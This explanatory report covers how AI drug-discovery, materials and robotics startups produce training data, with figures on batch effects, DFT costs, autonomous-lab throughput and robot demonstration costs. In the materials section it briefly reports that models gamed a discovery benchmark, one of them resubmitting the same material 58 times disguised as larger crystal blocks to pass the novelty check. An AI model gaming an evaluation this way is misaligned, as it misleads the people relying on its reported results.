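
Laboratories usually correct for batch effects by comparing treated wells with controls on the same plate. This works when the whole plate has shifted, but not when each well has shifted differently. In *Cell lines that share a well are not independent observations*, Huang (2026) tested Tahoe-100M for shifts in individual wells by comparing the two untreated wells on each plate. The cell lines had shifted together, whereas chance differences would have varied from line to line. The average shift of the other lines predicted a given line's shift with a median correlation of 0.70.

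Huang then compared wells that had received the same drug at the same dose. About 35% of what two random halves of one well had in common did not recur in the other well. The true share could be from 22% to 58%, because only nine drugs had suitable repeats at different positions. Some of it may come from the drug acting differently on different plates. The error can still mislead a statistical test that treats the cell lines as independent. Such a test found a significant difference between the two untreated wells on 5 of 13 plates, when chance alone should produce fewer than one.

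Parse called Tahoe's experiment highly reproducible because cells from two repeat plates grouped by cell line and not by plate. This is weak evidence, since cancer lines differ so much that they would probably form separate groups even if none of their drug responses repeated. Huang compared the responses directly and found that repeat wells on those two plates correlated at only about 0.5. Many of the repeat labels on another plate also failed a check, and the public data do not show whether the cause was record-keeping, dosing or handling.

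Image data have the same problem. Recursion's RxRx1, a public dataset from 2019, shows the effects of 1,108 gene-silencing molecules in 51 batches. The company used it for a contest in which models had to recognize the same treatment in batches left out of their training data.

The third problem is **redundancy**, when new readings mostly repeat what earlier ones have shown. Each cell yields thousands of gene counts, so Tahoe-100M contains hundreds of billions of numbers, but they come from 1,316 treated wells and 379 drugs. Many genes also rise and fall together. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) classifies only about 9% of the dataset's results, each for one drug, cell line and gene, as significant changes. The other 91% are useful, but a model could guess most of them by always predicting "no change."

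Leash's 44 billion measurements also include many repeats. Its 6.3 million molecules and roughly 1,000 proteins can form at most 6.3 billion pairs, which means an average of at least seven readings per pair. Repeats make each pair's result more reliable, but they do not add new chemistry. The molecules also overlap if they share building blocks. In the example with 185 blocks per round, the whole library contains only 555 blocks, and each appears in more than 34,000 molecules.

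Adding datasets together can count the same cells twice. *Virtual cells*, a 2026 review, warns that Arc's Virtual Cell Atlas contains both Tahoe-100M and scBaseCount, a collection of more than 502 million cells, so it is not independent of either. Some studies in scBaseCount may also appear in other popular collections.

### More data or better data?

When Ian Quigley, Leash's chief executive, launched the company, he argued that AI drug discovery needs far more data, according to Endpoints News' *Ex-Recursion team launches Leash Bio*. He points to chess, Go and image recognition, where large, carefully prepared datasets led to big improvements. But games are an easier case, because a computer can play millions of them for almost nothing and the winner is always clear, while a laboratory pays for every result and can't be sure it is right.

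There is also some evidence for his view from cells, despite the plateau that DenAdel's group found. Two other groups have reported a similar plateau, and all three blame a lack of variety in the data. Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026), in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, offer another explanation. A model that is too small cannot make use of more data, so a plateau may show only that the model needs to grow. They varied model size and data separately and fitted a scaling law of the same form as Chinchilla's:

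L = 2.90 + 20,500/N^0.81 + 4,280/D^0.57

*N* is again the number of parameters, but *D* is the number of cells instead of tokens. For the largest model, with 84 million parameters, training on a billion cells instead of 100 million lowers the loss from 3.03 to 2.94. That is close to the floor of 2.90, so another tenfold increase would lower the loss much less.

This law describes how well a model generates ordinary cells of a given type, but most drug companies want to know how cells respond to perturbations. Sharipov and colleagues tracked the loss on a perturbation benchmark during training and found that it fell and then rose, while the main loss kept falling. Training on more cells made the model better at its training task but did not steadily improve its ability to predict responses.

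Better data mostly means more varied data. *CellWorld* (2026), which trains models on cells in their positions within tissue, reports that a limited number of cells can be more useful when they come from many organs and tissue slides. Better data can also mean more careful experiments, such as repeating a drug test in distant wells or checking how strongly each CRISPR guide worked. These steps cost money without increasing the dataset's advertised size.

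Tahoe itself now plans to test a wider variety of conditions, with fewer cells for each. With Arc Institute and Biohub, it is making a dataset of more than 120 million cells from 225,000 combinations of drugs and patient models, or about 530 cells per combination, compared with about 1,770 in Tahoe-100M. Companies cannot keep cutting this number, though. When Parse analyzed fewer cells from one plate, it detected fewer genes that had responded to the drugs.

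A startup with a fixed budget would probably gain more by adding new drugs, cell types and wells than by collecting more cells from wells it already has. The plateau results come mostly from data on unperturbed cells, and nobody has yet tested a large model on a perturbation dataset with both a billion cells and great variety, so the results do not show that the startup should stop collecting data.

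### What makes a dataset hard to copy

**Rare samples** offer the strongest protection against rivals. NOETIK, a cancer startup, pairs measurements of tumors with records of how the patients fared after treatment. Even a well-funded rival would have to find hospitals willing to share such samples, or wait years for new patients' results. GSK agreed to pay NOETIK $50 million upfront for access to its models, according to Bessemer.

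Know-how makes a dataset hard to copy for a while. Tahoe, for example, has to keep the 50 cell lines in its wells in balance, or the fastest-growing ones will crowd out the rest. *Tahoe-100M* presents the balanced mixture as a central part of the company's method. But know-how spreads when scientists change jobs and when companies publish their methods to win credibility. Xaira described its freezing process in a paper when it released X-Atlas/Orion.

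Failed results are also hard to get, since researchers seldom publish them. Leash records millions of molecules that did not bind, tested under the same conditions as those that did. A rival would have to pay for much the same experiments to get equivalent data.

Timing also affects how much the data is worth to a company. Tahoe said it would share its billion-cell dataset with a single partner. The dataset it is making with Arc and Biohub will go to the three organizations first and to the public later. A year's head start is valuable only if a company can use the data in that time, for example to train a model or start a drug program.

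Cheaper instruments reduce all of these advantages except rare samples. In 2017, 10x Genomics made a dataset of a million cells to demonstrate its technology. A newer version of its kits can process 384 samples and 100 million cells in a week, according to The Scientist's *10x Genomics Launches the Next Generation of Chromium Flex*. For Tahoe-100M, Parse needed 14 days for barcoding alone. Many companies can now afford the $1.27 million in materials for a dataset that took a startup's best efforts in 2024.

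Open releases can quickly remove a startup's data advantage. Users have downloaded Tahoe-100M more than 250,000 times, so a startup gains little from a private dataset of the same drugs and cell lines. X-Atlas/Orion is free only for non-commercial use, which protects Xaira better against other companies than against universities. Leash made more than 60% of its measurements after April 2024, which shows how quickly a company has to keep adding data.

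### Selling data, cells and practice laboratories

Some companies make money by producing or cleaning data for others. Parse Biosciences runs a service called GigaLab that processes cells for customers, and will use it to produce 300 million cell profiles for Tahoe. Competitors can hire the same laboratory, which makes Tahoe easier to copy. Rancho Biosciences charges companies to join its *Perturb-Seq Data Alliance*, which cleans public gene-perturbation datasets once and shares the result so that members don't each have to do the same work.

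bit.bio, a British company, sells the cells. It turns stem cells into more than 50 types of human cell, including heart, liver and nerve cells, and makes them in consistent batches. This helps with two weaknesses of cell data, the reliance on cancer lines and the variation between batches. The company raised $25 million in November 2026, ten months after a $50 million round, reports Stanciuc (2026), in *bit.bio raises $25M Series D*. Sales of vials had risen 76% and orders 34%, so the average order had grown by about 31%. A supplier like this can do well even if most of its customers' AI models fail, as long as they keep experimenting.

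The newest product is a training environment for AI agents. Leash introduced one, called Minos, in October 2026. In Minos, an agent chooses an experiment, receives a result that Leash has already measured, and decides what to try next. Since nobody has to rerun the experiment, an agent can finish a research campaign at the speed of a computer. Agents completed about 100,000 campaigns in the first six weeks. Leading models often stuck with approaches that were not working and did not adjust to contrary evidence.

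This kind of training can work in biology. A conference talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026) argues that although broad scientific goals are hard to check, a program can verify the answers to many steps in a data analysis. Developers can reward an agent for getting those steps right. Leash says that training in its environments greatly improves models, but it had not published those results when it raised $11 million in November.

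An environment made of recorded results can provide results only for experiments that someone has already run, and it includes any errors in them. If a molecule's DNA tag was wrong, Minos could reward an agent for choosing a molecule that does not bind, and the agent could not order a new test.

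## How do materials startups make their own data?

Materials startups calculate some of their data on computers and measure the rest in laboratories. Researchers can calculate the predicted properties of a material that may never have existed, but they need an experiment to find out what a furnace has produced. Calculated data are far more plentiful. One open dataset holds more than 140 million calculations, whereas a robotic laboratory with four furnaces might make about 17,500 samples a year.

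### What a DFT calculation gives

A researcher gives a density functional theory (DFT) program a list of atoms and their positions. The program calculates how the electrons are distributed around the atoms, then returns the total energy of the arrangement and the force on each atom. Comparing the energies of different arrangements shows which is most stable.

The computing time for each calculation rises roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, as Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*. Doubling the number of atoms therefore makes the calculation take about eight times as long. The program describes the electrons as waves and has to keep every wave distinct from every other. With twice as many waves, it has four times as many pairs to check, each over twice as much space. A structure with 350 atoms takes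 about 343 times as long as one with 50 atoms and the same mix of elements.

Machine-learned interatomic potentials, which learn to imitate DFT, avoid most of this computation because they do not calculate electrons. A typical model treats each atom as a point that exchanges information with neighbors within about 6 ångströms, or a few atoms away, so doubling the number of atoms only about doubles the work. But such a model can miss the pull between electric charges that are farther apart. Levine and colleagues test for this by moving molecules apart and checking whether the predicted energy changes correctly.

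### OMol25 and its computing bill

Meta led the OMol25 project, which produced a collection of more than 140 million DFT calculations. It covers 83 elements and includes fragments of proteins, metal complexes and battery electrolytes. Earlier collections were hard to combine because research groups had used versions of DFT that differed in quality, according to *UMA* (2025). The OMol25 team used one accurate version throughout and recalculated several older collections to match.

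The calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour), or about 47 per structure. Samuel Blau of Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory that took part, says this was over ten times more than any previous dataset had needed. At an assumed price of two cents per core-hour, the calculations would cost $132 million, or 44% of Periodic Labs' $300 million seed round. Meta probably paid much less because it ran nearly all of them on servers that would otherwise have been idle, an option few startups have.

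Companies want learned models because simulating atomic motion with DFT is expensive. Simulating one billionth of a second takes about a million steps. At 47 core-hours per step, that would cost $940,000 by the same calculation.

Meta released OMol25 under a license that allows commercial use, so a startup and its competitors can all train on it without paying for it. For companies that work on solids such as alloys and superconductors, the sister dataset OMat24 is more relevant. It has about 118 million calculations covering 89 elements, according to *Zatom-2* (2026).

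Only a very large company or a government could easily have paid for the general OMol25 dataset, but many seed-funded startups could afford to add their own calculations in a narrow area. At OMol25's average cost, 100,000 new calculations would come to about $94,000.

### Why a stable material may be impossible to make

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME project had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classed 380,000 of them as stable. The project's leader, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, later co-founded Periodic. GNoME only made predictions. The crystals it classed as stable had passed the same kind of energy test that Matbench Discovery uses, and that test does not show how to make them.

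Berkeley Lab's A-Lab is a robotic laboratory for making powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports the lab's attempts to make 57 compounds that were stable or very nearly stable according to calculations by the Materials Project, a public database. The researchers also cross-checked the targets against DeepMind's data. In 17 days, the A-Lab made 36 of the compounds and failed to make 17. The results for the other four were unclear.

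Slow reactions caused 11 of the 17 failures. The ingredients first formed other compounds, and turning those into the target would have released so little energy that the reaction stalled. When the researchers ground up the products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they got two more of the targets. In another case, an ingredient evaporated before it could react. One target melted and cooled into a glass instead of a crystal, and one didn't form because other compounds were more stable, as its calculated energy had suggested.

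For the remaining three, the calculations were probably wrong. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, for example, produced LaMnO₃ instead. DFT predicts that LaMnO₃ is highly unstable, but chemists have long been able to make it. A model trained on these calculations would learn the same mistake.

Among the 57 targets, the more stable compounds were not clearly easier to make. Stability may still matter, because the researchers had already excluded everything that looked unstable, but the result suggests that calculating it more precisely won't help much in choosing among the remaining candidates.

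A material can also be easy to make but useless. Before choosing targets, the team dropped compounds containing radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, along with several classes that are awkward to handle. Removing compounds already in the literature left 432 candidates. Of these, 146 were predicted to survive in air, and the team chose 57 whose ingredients were easy to get. The A-Lab tested only whether each compound had formed, not whether it would improve a battery or a chip.

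At 36 compounds every 17 days, working through GNoME's 380,000 stable candidates would take about 490 years.

### The dispute over the A-Lab's compounds

The first version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported a higher success count for the A-Lab, with 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. Other scientists disputed that the compounds were novel and objected that the X-ray measurements did not clearly identify them.

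Szymanski and colleagues replied in an *Author Correction* (2026) that by "novel" they had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They changed the wording, including the title, which now refers to "inorganic materials." They also removed from the reported successes one compound that they had mistakenly included in the software's training data. They then reanalyzed the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. Outside reviewers checked the new analysis.

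The reply is fairly convincing on identification, since nine-tenths of the original successes still counted. But a sample did not have to be pure to count as a success, and many of the samples contained large amounts of by-products. The critics were more convincing on novelty. Most readers would take "novel materials" to mean materials that nobody had made before, and the corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. The A-Lab showed that robots can make compounds without being given a recipe. That result is valuable to a company that wants data, but it is much weaker evidence that robots can discover materials.

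### More than 500 candidates and one plausible recipe

General-purpose AI models can now propose materials too. Discovered Materials, a San Francisco startup with $9 million in seed funding, asked seven language models to find electrical insulators that could carry heat out of stacked computer chips. Its *Material Discovery Bench* accepts a candidate only if calculations show that it conducts heat well, has suitable electrical properties, is strong enough and holds together when its atoms vibrate. The models produced more than 500 candidates.

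Each model also had to write a recipe for making its material as a thin film. A separate language model graded the recipes against criteria written by specialists, who also reviewed and calibrated its grading. The grader rated only one recipe plausible enough to try in a laboratory. It came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had submitted 80 candidates. The grader found critical flaws in 81% of GPT-5.6 Sol's recipes, 96% of Claude Opus 5's and all of Kimi K3's.

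These results measure how well the models write recipes, so some of the other materials may still be possible to make. Newer models may also write better recipes. The one plausible recipe may fail, and as of October 2026 the company was trying it but had not reported success, according to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026).

The benchmark counted a material as new if it found no record of anyone depositing it as a thin film under the specified conditions, so chemists may already know some of the 500 in other forms. The models also exploited flaws in the benchmark. In one earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing larger and larger blocks of its repeating crystal, which the novelty check did not recognize as the same material.

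Discovered Materials says that a laboratory run takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars. The A-Lab tried about six recipes per target. If these films needed as many attempts at $300 each, testing 500 candidates would cost about $900,000, or a tenth of the startup's seed round. The company can afford to test many of its candidates, but it has a strong reason to discard hopeless recipes first.

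### One cycle in an autonomous lab

Periodic's first laboratory also makes materials from powders. Midha lists superconductors, magnets and heat shields among its targets. Cubuk says the robots need about as much dexterity as the coffee-making robots in airports, according to Maini. Periodic has not published its procedure in detail, but Cubuk was also an author of the A-Lab paper, which describes the method step by step:

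1. **Choose a recipe.** The A-Lab's software looks for similar materials in 33,343 published procedures and borrows their ingredients. A second model suggests a temperature. At Periodic, a language model reads the literature and runs simulations to narrow the choice.
2. **Weigh and mix.** A machine weighs the powders into a vial and mixes them with ethanol and small ceramic balls for nine minutes. The mixture then dries in a small heatproof cup called a crucible.
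3. **Heat.** A robot arm loads up to eight crucibles into a furnace, which holds them at the chosen temperature for four hours.
4. **Measure.** Another arm grinds the cooled product and puts it into an X-ray machine. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of their atoms, so each material gives its own pattern of peaks.
5. **Interpret.** A neural network compares the pattern with those of known and predicted materials and estimates how much of each the sample contains.
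6. **Choose again.** If the target makes up no more than half of the product, the software tries another recipe.

The last step can improve a recipe considerably. The A-Lab's first attempts to make CaFe₂P₂O₉ stalled at two intermediate compounds that had little energy left to release. The software then chose ingredients that formed a different intermediate, which had almost ten times as much energy left for the final reaction, and the yield rose by about 70%.

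Periodic has put particular effort into interpreting its laboratory data. Soon after it set up a small laboratory, its scientists told Fedus that they could not make sense of all the data, 机器之心 reports. In September 2026 the company released Periodic Neon, a model with about 1 trillion parameters, further trained on the company's own laboratory data to read X-ray patterns. Periodic says that Neon outperformed GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built.

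Lila Sciences runs a version of this cycle in what it calls AI Science Factories, which handle biology and chemistry as well as materials. An AI agent turns each proposed experiment into instructions that specify details such as volumes, temperatures and final measurements. Robots carry them out, and the results go back into training the model, according to Sacra. A photograph in MIT DMSE's *AI-driven labs aim to accelerate materials discovery* (2025) shows some of Lila's materials, thin films that its staff send on for tests of structure and function. Testing function gives information that the A-Lab's X-ray patterns alone could not.

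### How much data the labs produce

The academic and industrial labs that publish their results have disclosed more about their output than the startups have.

| Laboratory | Disclosed output |
|---|---|
| A-Lab, stated capacity | 100–200 samples a day |
| A-Lab, 17-day campaign | 353 recipes, about 21 a day |
| Samsung ASTRAL | 224 reactions in a few weeks |
| Lila Sciences | hundreds of "experimental iterations" a week |
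| Periodic Labs | — |

Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) gives the stated capacity, and the Department of Energy's *New Approach to Materials Synthesis* gives the ASTRAL figure. Lila's figure comes from Sacra and does not separate materials from biology, and an iteration could mean one sample or a whole plate of them. Lila Sciences also says its systems have made thousands of discoveries, but that number depends on what it counts as one. The title of NeuronFeed's *Lila Sciences Builds 10 Trillion Scientific Reasoning Tokens* gives the size of Lila's data in tokens, which can't be converted into a number of experiments.

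Neither startup has disclosed how many samples it makes a day, how many furnaces it runs or what share of its recipes work. Investors are paying partly for the startups' datasets, and without these figures outsiders cannot easily judge what the money has bought.

The A-Lab's published settings allow a rough estimate for a laboratory of its kind:

samples per day = furnaces × samples per furnace × 24 / hours per batch

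At the A-Lab's heating rates, a furnace would take about 3 hours to reach 1,000 °C, including a deliberately slow start, and would then hold that temperature for 4 hours. The paper does not give a cooling time. If cooling takes 9 hours, each run takes about 16 hours, and four furnaces with eight samples each can process 4 × 8 × 24 / 16 = 48 samples a day, or 17,520 a year.

Heating and cooling limit the laboratory's output because the other steps are faster. A mixer that handles one vial at a time takes nine minutes per sample, so it could prepare 160 samples a day. The X-ray machine takes eight minutes per scan, so it could measure 180.

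| Furnaces | Hours at full temperature | Hours per batch | Samples per day | Samples per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 48 | 17,520 |
| 4 | 12 | 24 | 32 | 11,680 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 96 | 35,040 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 160 (mixer's limit) | 58,400 |

A startup can remove this limit by buying more furnaces, but beyond about 13 it also needs a second mixer. It could also hold the temperature for 12 hours instead of 4, which would cut output by a third but give slow reactions, the A-Lab's most common problem, more time to finish.

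In its 17-day campaign, the A-Lab tested fewer than half as many samples a day as this estimate allows. One likely reason is that it heated the first recipes for each target, at most five, in one batch, which could leave places in the furnace empty. Later recipes also had to wait for earlier results. To keep its furnaces full, a laboratory needs to work on many targets at once.

Once a lab has enough furnaces, interpreting the X-ray patterns of its samples can become the next bottleneck. If a scientist needed half an hour to check each pattern, 48 samples a day would require three people working eight hours each. Software can check the patterns much faster, but its mistakes go into the training data.

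Even at 17,520 samples a year, a laboratory would need about 8,000 years to match the number of calculations in OMol25. The value of experimental data therefore has to come from what they add to calculations, such as showing whether a recipe works.

### What failed experiments are worth

Papers rarely report failed recipes, so a model trained only on papers could fit nearly every example by predicting that every recipe produces its target. That prediction would have been wrong for 70% of the A-Lab's 353 recipes.

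Records of failed experiments also save work. The A-Lab identified 88 reactions between pairs of compounds and recorded what they formed. If a new recipe led to the same intermediate compounds as one that had already failed, the software could skip testing it at higher temperatures. Szymanski and colleagues found that this could reduce the number of recipes to consider by up to 80%. A company that keeps such records can use them for later target materials.

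A failed recipe does not prove that a material is impossible to make. For six targets, the A-Lab's first recipes produced none of the material, but a later recipe worked. Two more targets formed only after the researchers reground the samples by hand. A model that learned to treat every failure as final would reject materials that a longer or hotter reaction could produce.

The records therefore have to include what the scientists were trying to do and exactly how they did it. Fedus says that even a 20-year-old set of simulations is almost useless without this context, because nobody can tell whether a result was a success or a failure. Periodic first had its scientists wear GoPro cameras around the laboratory to capture these details, but they didn't like them, so they now record voice notes and upload their notebooks.

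## How do robotics startups collect training data?

Robotics startups collect most of their training data by recording people as they steer robots, work with special grippers or wear cameras. A robot control model has to produce motor commands, often 50 times a second. The web has plenty of text and pictures but few recordings of such commands, because nobody had a reason to make them for everyday tasks. A video of someone opening a jar shows roughly how the hands moved, but not how hard the fingers squeezed. *A Generative Paradigm for Building Generalist Robots* (2024), a doctoral thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, attributes the shortage to the labor required to collect physical data.

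### From remote control to ordinary video

**Remote operation**, or teleoperation, gives the most faithful data because each recording contains the commands that moved the robot. The operator moves a matching pair of arms or wears a virtual-reality headset, and the robot copies the movements. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi recorded robots taking Lego apart for 338 hours and folding towels for 400 hours. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that the amount of data collected depends directly on the number of robots and the hours they run. The operators also never touch the objects, so the recordings miss much of how people use contact.

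**Hand-held grippers** allow data to be collected without a robot. A person does a task while holding a gripper with a camera on it, and the recording captures the gripper's path. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Xiaomi Robotics, 2026) describes more than 100,000 hours of this data from homes, offices, factories and other places. An AI model wrote descriptions of all the clips in about two weeks. Xiaomi then added over 7,200 hours of data from its own robots, because moving a gripper by hand differs from controlling a robot's arm.

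The startup Generalist has an even larger collection, which had reached 270,000 hours by November 2025 and was growing by over 10,000 a week, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. By April 2026 it had more than 500,000 hours. Generalist had called the collection robotics data, but now says that the initial training used only recordings from low-cost devices worn by people. These hours are therefore not equivalent to the "tens of thousands of hours" of robot demonstrations that Physical Intelligence used for its November 2025 model.

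**Wearable cameras** leave people's hands free. In *EgoScale*, a team led by NVIDIA (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of video, mostly from head-mounted cameras. Software located 21 points on each hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand. The team then added about 50 hours of data from people and 4 hours from robots doing similar tasks in matching scenes. After both stages, the model learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It succeeded 88% of the time, while models that skipped either stage failed.

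**Simulation** needs no operator or robot once someone has built the virtual scene. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) estimates that one consumer graphics card can generate 500 demonstrations in three hours, about five times as fast as remote operation. But small errors in simulated contact can ruin a grasp, while a robot crossing a room can be several centimeters off course without harm.

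Ordinary video is the cheapest source. *HumanScale* (2026) draws on a collection of one million hours of human activity and notes that footage from the web costs nothing to record. Developers still have to filter it, check it for privacy problems and estimate the hand movements. Physical Intelligence found in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) that its models learned more from human video after training on a wider variety of robot data, so video seems to supplement robot data more than replace it.

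**Robots' own attempts** at tasks show developers which mistakes a model makes. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trains models on these attempts. A robot tries a task, and a person records whether it succeeded and sometimes takes control to correct it. A second model learns to predict how far the robot is from finishing. If an action brings the robot closer to success than expected, the software labels it as an improvement. The robot model trains on both good and bad actions, and developers then prompt it for the good ones. On some of the hardest tasks, this method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

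Physical Intelligence's next model also learned from failures and clumsy demonstrations. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) labeled recordings by speed, quality and mistakes, then trained models to fold laundry on the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations, or on all of them. Adding worse recordings kept improving performance with the labels but could reduce it without them. Good labels may therefore let a company use recordings it would otherwise have thrown away.

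### Does more data make better robots?

Zheng and colleagues trained the same model on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video and tested how well it predicted hand movements in new videos. The squared error closely followed this formula:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines *D* as hours of video, but that would make the error negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002. The formula would still give an error of zero at about 3 million hours, so the trend has to flatten before then.

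After further training on at most 100 robot demonstrations per task, the same models also controlled robots better as the amount of human video grew. Their average completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The score gives partial credit, so 0.71 does not mean the robots finished 71% of the tasks.

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) varied the amount of human video from none to 7,831 hours while keeping the robot data fixed. Success on four real-world tasks rose with each increase in video. With 20 trials per task, chance alone could move an average success rate of 50% by about 11 percentage points either way, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single gain.

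Generalist fitted a power law, a formula in which each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage:

L = (D_c / D)^α

Here *D* is the number of recorded movements, and *D_c* and α are constants fitted for each task. Generalist trained models on different amounts of data, then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks. Models that started with more data made smaller errors on all 16 and succeeded more often on real robots in blind comparisons. Generalist and NVIDIA both profit if customers believe that more data and computing will keep helping, but other developers have found the same trend. *Motus2* (2026) reports it for two-camera video, and *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites a model, Dyna-2, that kept improving up to one million hours.

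Xiaomi tested scaling on only about 20,000 of its 100,000 hours of data because its computing was limited. Within that range, adding data helped more than making the model larger.

Variety matters as well as volume. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied 20% of their robot data, the model did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Removing a random 20% reduced performance far less. Generalist concluded that quality and variety matter more than volume, but prediction error on dexterous tasks differed by only about 5% between the best and worst of the eight datasets it compared.

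### What independent assessments found in 2026

*Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 Epoch AI report by Rivière and Denain, assessed robots on 14 tasks. Robots already picked varied items in warehouses with over 99% reliability, but most other object-handling tasks remained in the laboratory. Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, and few demonstrations tested unfamiliar objects or places. The assessment is independent, but much of its evidence comes from companies' own demonstrations.

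*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026), published in April, reported Stanford HAI's finding that robots fail about 88% of household tasks. The same month, Generalist announced that its new model succeeded 99% of the time on average across several tasks. Its previous model averaged 64%, and a version without the initial training on human recordings averaged 19%. The Stanford and Generalist results are compatible because Generalist trained its model further for repetitive jobs, such as folding boxes and packing phones, using about an hour of robot data for each. Generalist acknowledges that the model fell short of 99% on other tasks it tried.

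Robots will probably succeed less often at first on a customer's new task. In August, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported 59% success on ten simple tasks after one demonstration, and 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task. Ai and colleagues report over 90% on many familiar tasks, but 60% to 80% on unfamiliar ones.

A roboticist designed a "Robot Olympics" of household challenges that he thought would require a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's robots completed many of them using only cameras, and he told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*). Rivière and Denain report that the robots had an average success rate of about 52%, with less than nine hours of training data for most tasks.

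Public rankings could make such claims easier to compare, but testing real robots is expensive and companies can game the results. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams that volunteered to compare models for one ranking, RoboArena, but often did not finish their assigned comparisons.

### What 100,000 hours cost

*Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) gives the most useful figures for a cost estimate. Operating a robot remotely took two people and produced about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour, while one person recording their own hands produced about 45 minutes per hour.

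*HumanScale* puts a low-cost remote-operation station at about $20,000, and a wearable recording system mentioned in the survey of robotic hands costs $600. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that workers cost $25 an hour, equipment lasts 5,000 hours, and 20% of recordings are unusable.

| | Remote operation | Recording people |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours for 100,000 usable hours | 536,000 | 167,000 |
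| Wages | $13.4 million | $4.2 million |
| Equipment | $1.1 million | $0.02 million |
| Total | $14.5 million | $4.2 million |
| Cost per usable hour | $145 | $42 |

Wages make up over 90% of the cost of remote operation. At a wage of $10 an hour, the totals would fall to about $6.4 million and $1.7 million. Replacing the $20,000 stations with humanoids like Figure's, which Rivière and Denain price at $130,000, would raise the first total from $14.5 million to about $20 million. The estimate leaves out rent, repairs, managers and scene preparation.

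Even remote operation would cost only about 2.4% of the $600 million that Physical Intelligence raised in November 2025. Organizing the work is harder than funding it, because the company would need about 134 stations and 268 operators to finish in a year with one shift a day.

The gap is wider per demonstration because people work faster with their own hands than by remote operation. The Virtual Try-On team collected 214 human demonstrations per person-hour, compared with 38 by remote operation. Other studies found smaller gaps. *EgoHumanoid* (2026) found human recording about twice as fast as remote operation, and *HumanoidUMI* (2026) found that robot-free recording produced 2.2 times as many valid demonstrations on two tasks without walking.

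An hour of recordings of people can be nearly as useful as an hour of remotely operating a robot, at least for some tasks. In *EgoLoAF* (2026), a humanoid that learned new tasks from human recordings scored 73.1, compared with 74.4 for one that learned from the same amount of remote operation. But the first model also received hints about where to grasp objects, which may explain part of its score. A company would probably do best to collect most of its data by recording people and use remote operation only to teach the model to control a particular robot.

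### Which laboratory jobs need flexible robots?

Laboratories already automate work that repeats the same movements between known positions. Machines fill plates with 96 or 384 wells, move the plates to incubators and photograph the cells. These machines do not need a general-purpose model because the plates have standard dimensions. The A-Lab's arms can load crucibles into a furnace for the same reason.

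Flexible robots would help with work that changes from one experiment to the next, such as opening unfamiliar containers, clearing a blockage or using an instrument designed for human hands. Such a robot might, for example, have taken over the A-Lab researchers' manual regrinding without a redesign of the laboratory.

In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, which resembles laboratory work, the robot had to draw liquid from one tube with a syringe, inject it into another tube and throw the syringe away. The researchers considered it their hardest task. Such tests are far from laboratory standards. In this one, a robot could earn half the points without putting any liquid into the second tube, and the score didn't depend on how much liquid it transferred, which could decide whether an experiment is valid.

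Small errors accumulate over a long procedure. A robot that completes each step correctly 99% of the time will finish a 100-step experiment without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 90%. Lab errors can also be harder to notice than a dropped box in a warehouse. A robot that adds too little of a chemical may produce a wrong but believable result, which then enters the training data.

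Precision also makes demonstrations more expensive. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) tested three tasks, including putting a peg into a hole, and found this relationship:

log(N) = a + b / (P − c)

*N* is the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, *P* is the error the task allows, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. If *a* and *c* are zero, halving the allowed error squares the number of demonstrations, for example from 100 to 10,000. For precise tasks, such as filling a plate with wells 4.5 millimeters apart, a conventional liquid-handling machine will often be the better choice.

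### Automata and Medra

Automata, a London company, makes fixed automation easier to rearrange. It sells modular robotic equipment along with software that schedules experiments and collects their data. In January 2026 it raised $45 million and expanded its partnership with the instrument maker Danaher, whose venture arm joined the round, according to Entrepreneurs First's *2026-Q1 Portfolio News* (2026). The announcement says that the product improves throughput and reproducibility but gives no measurements of either.

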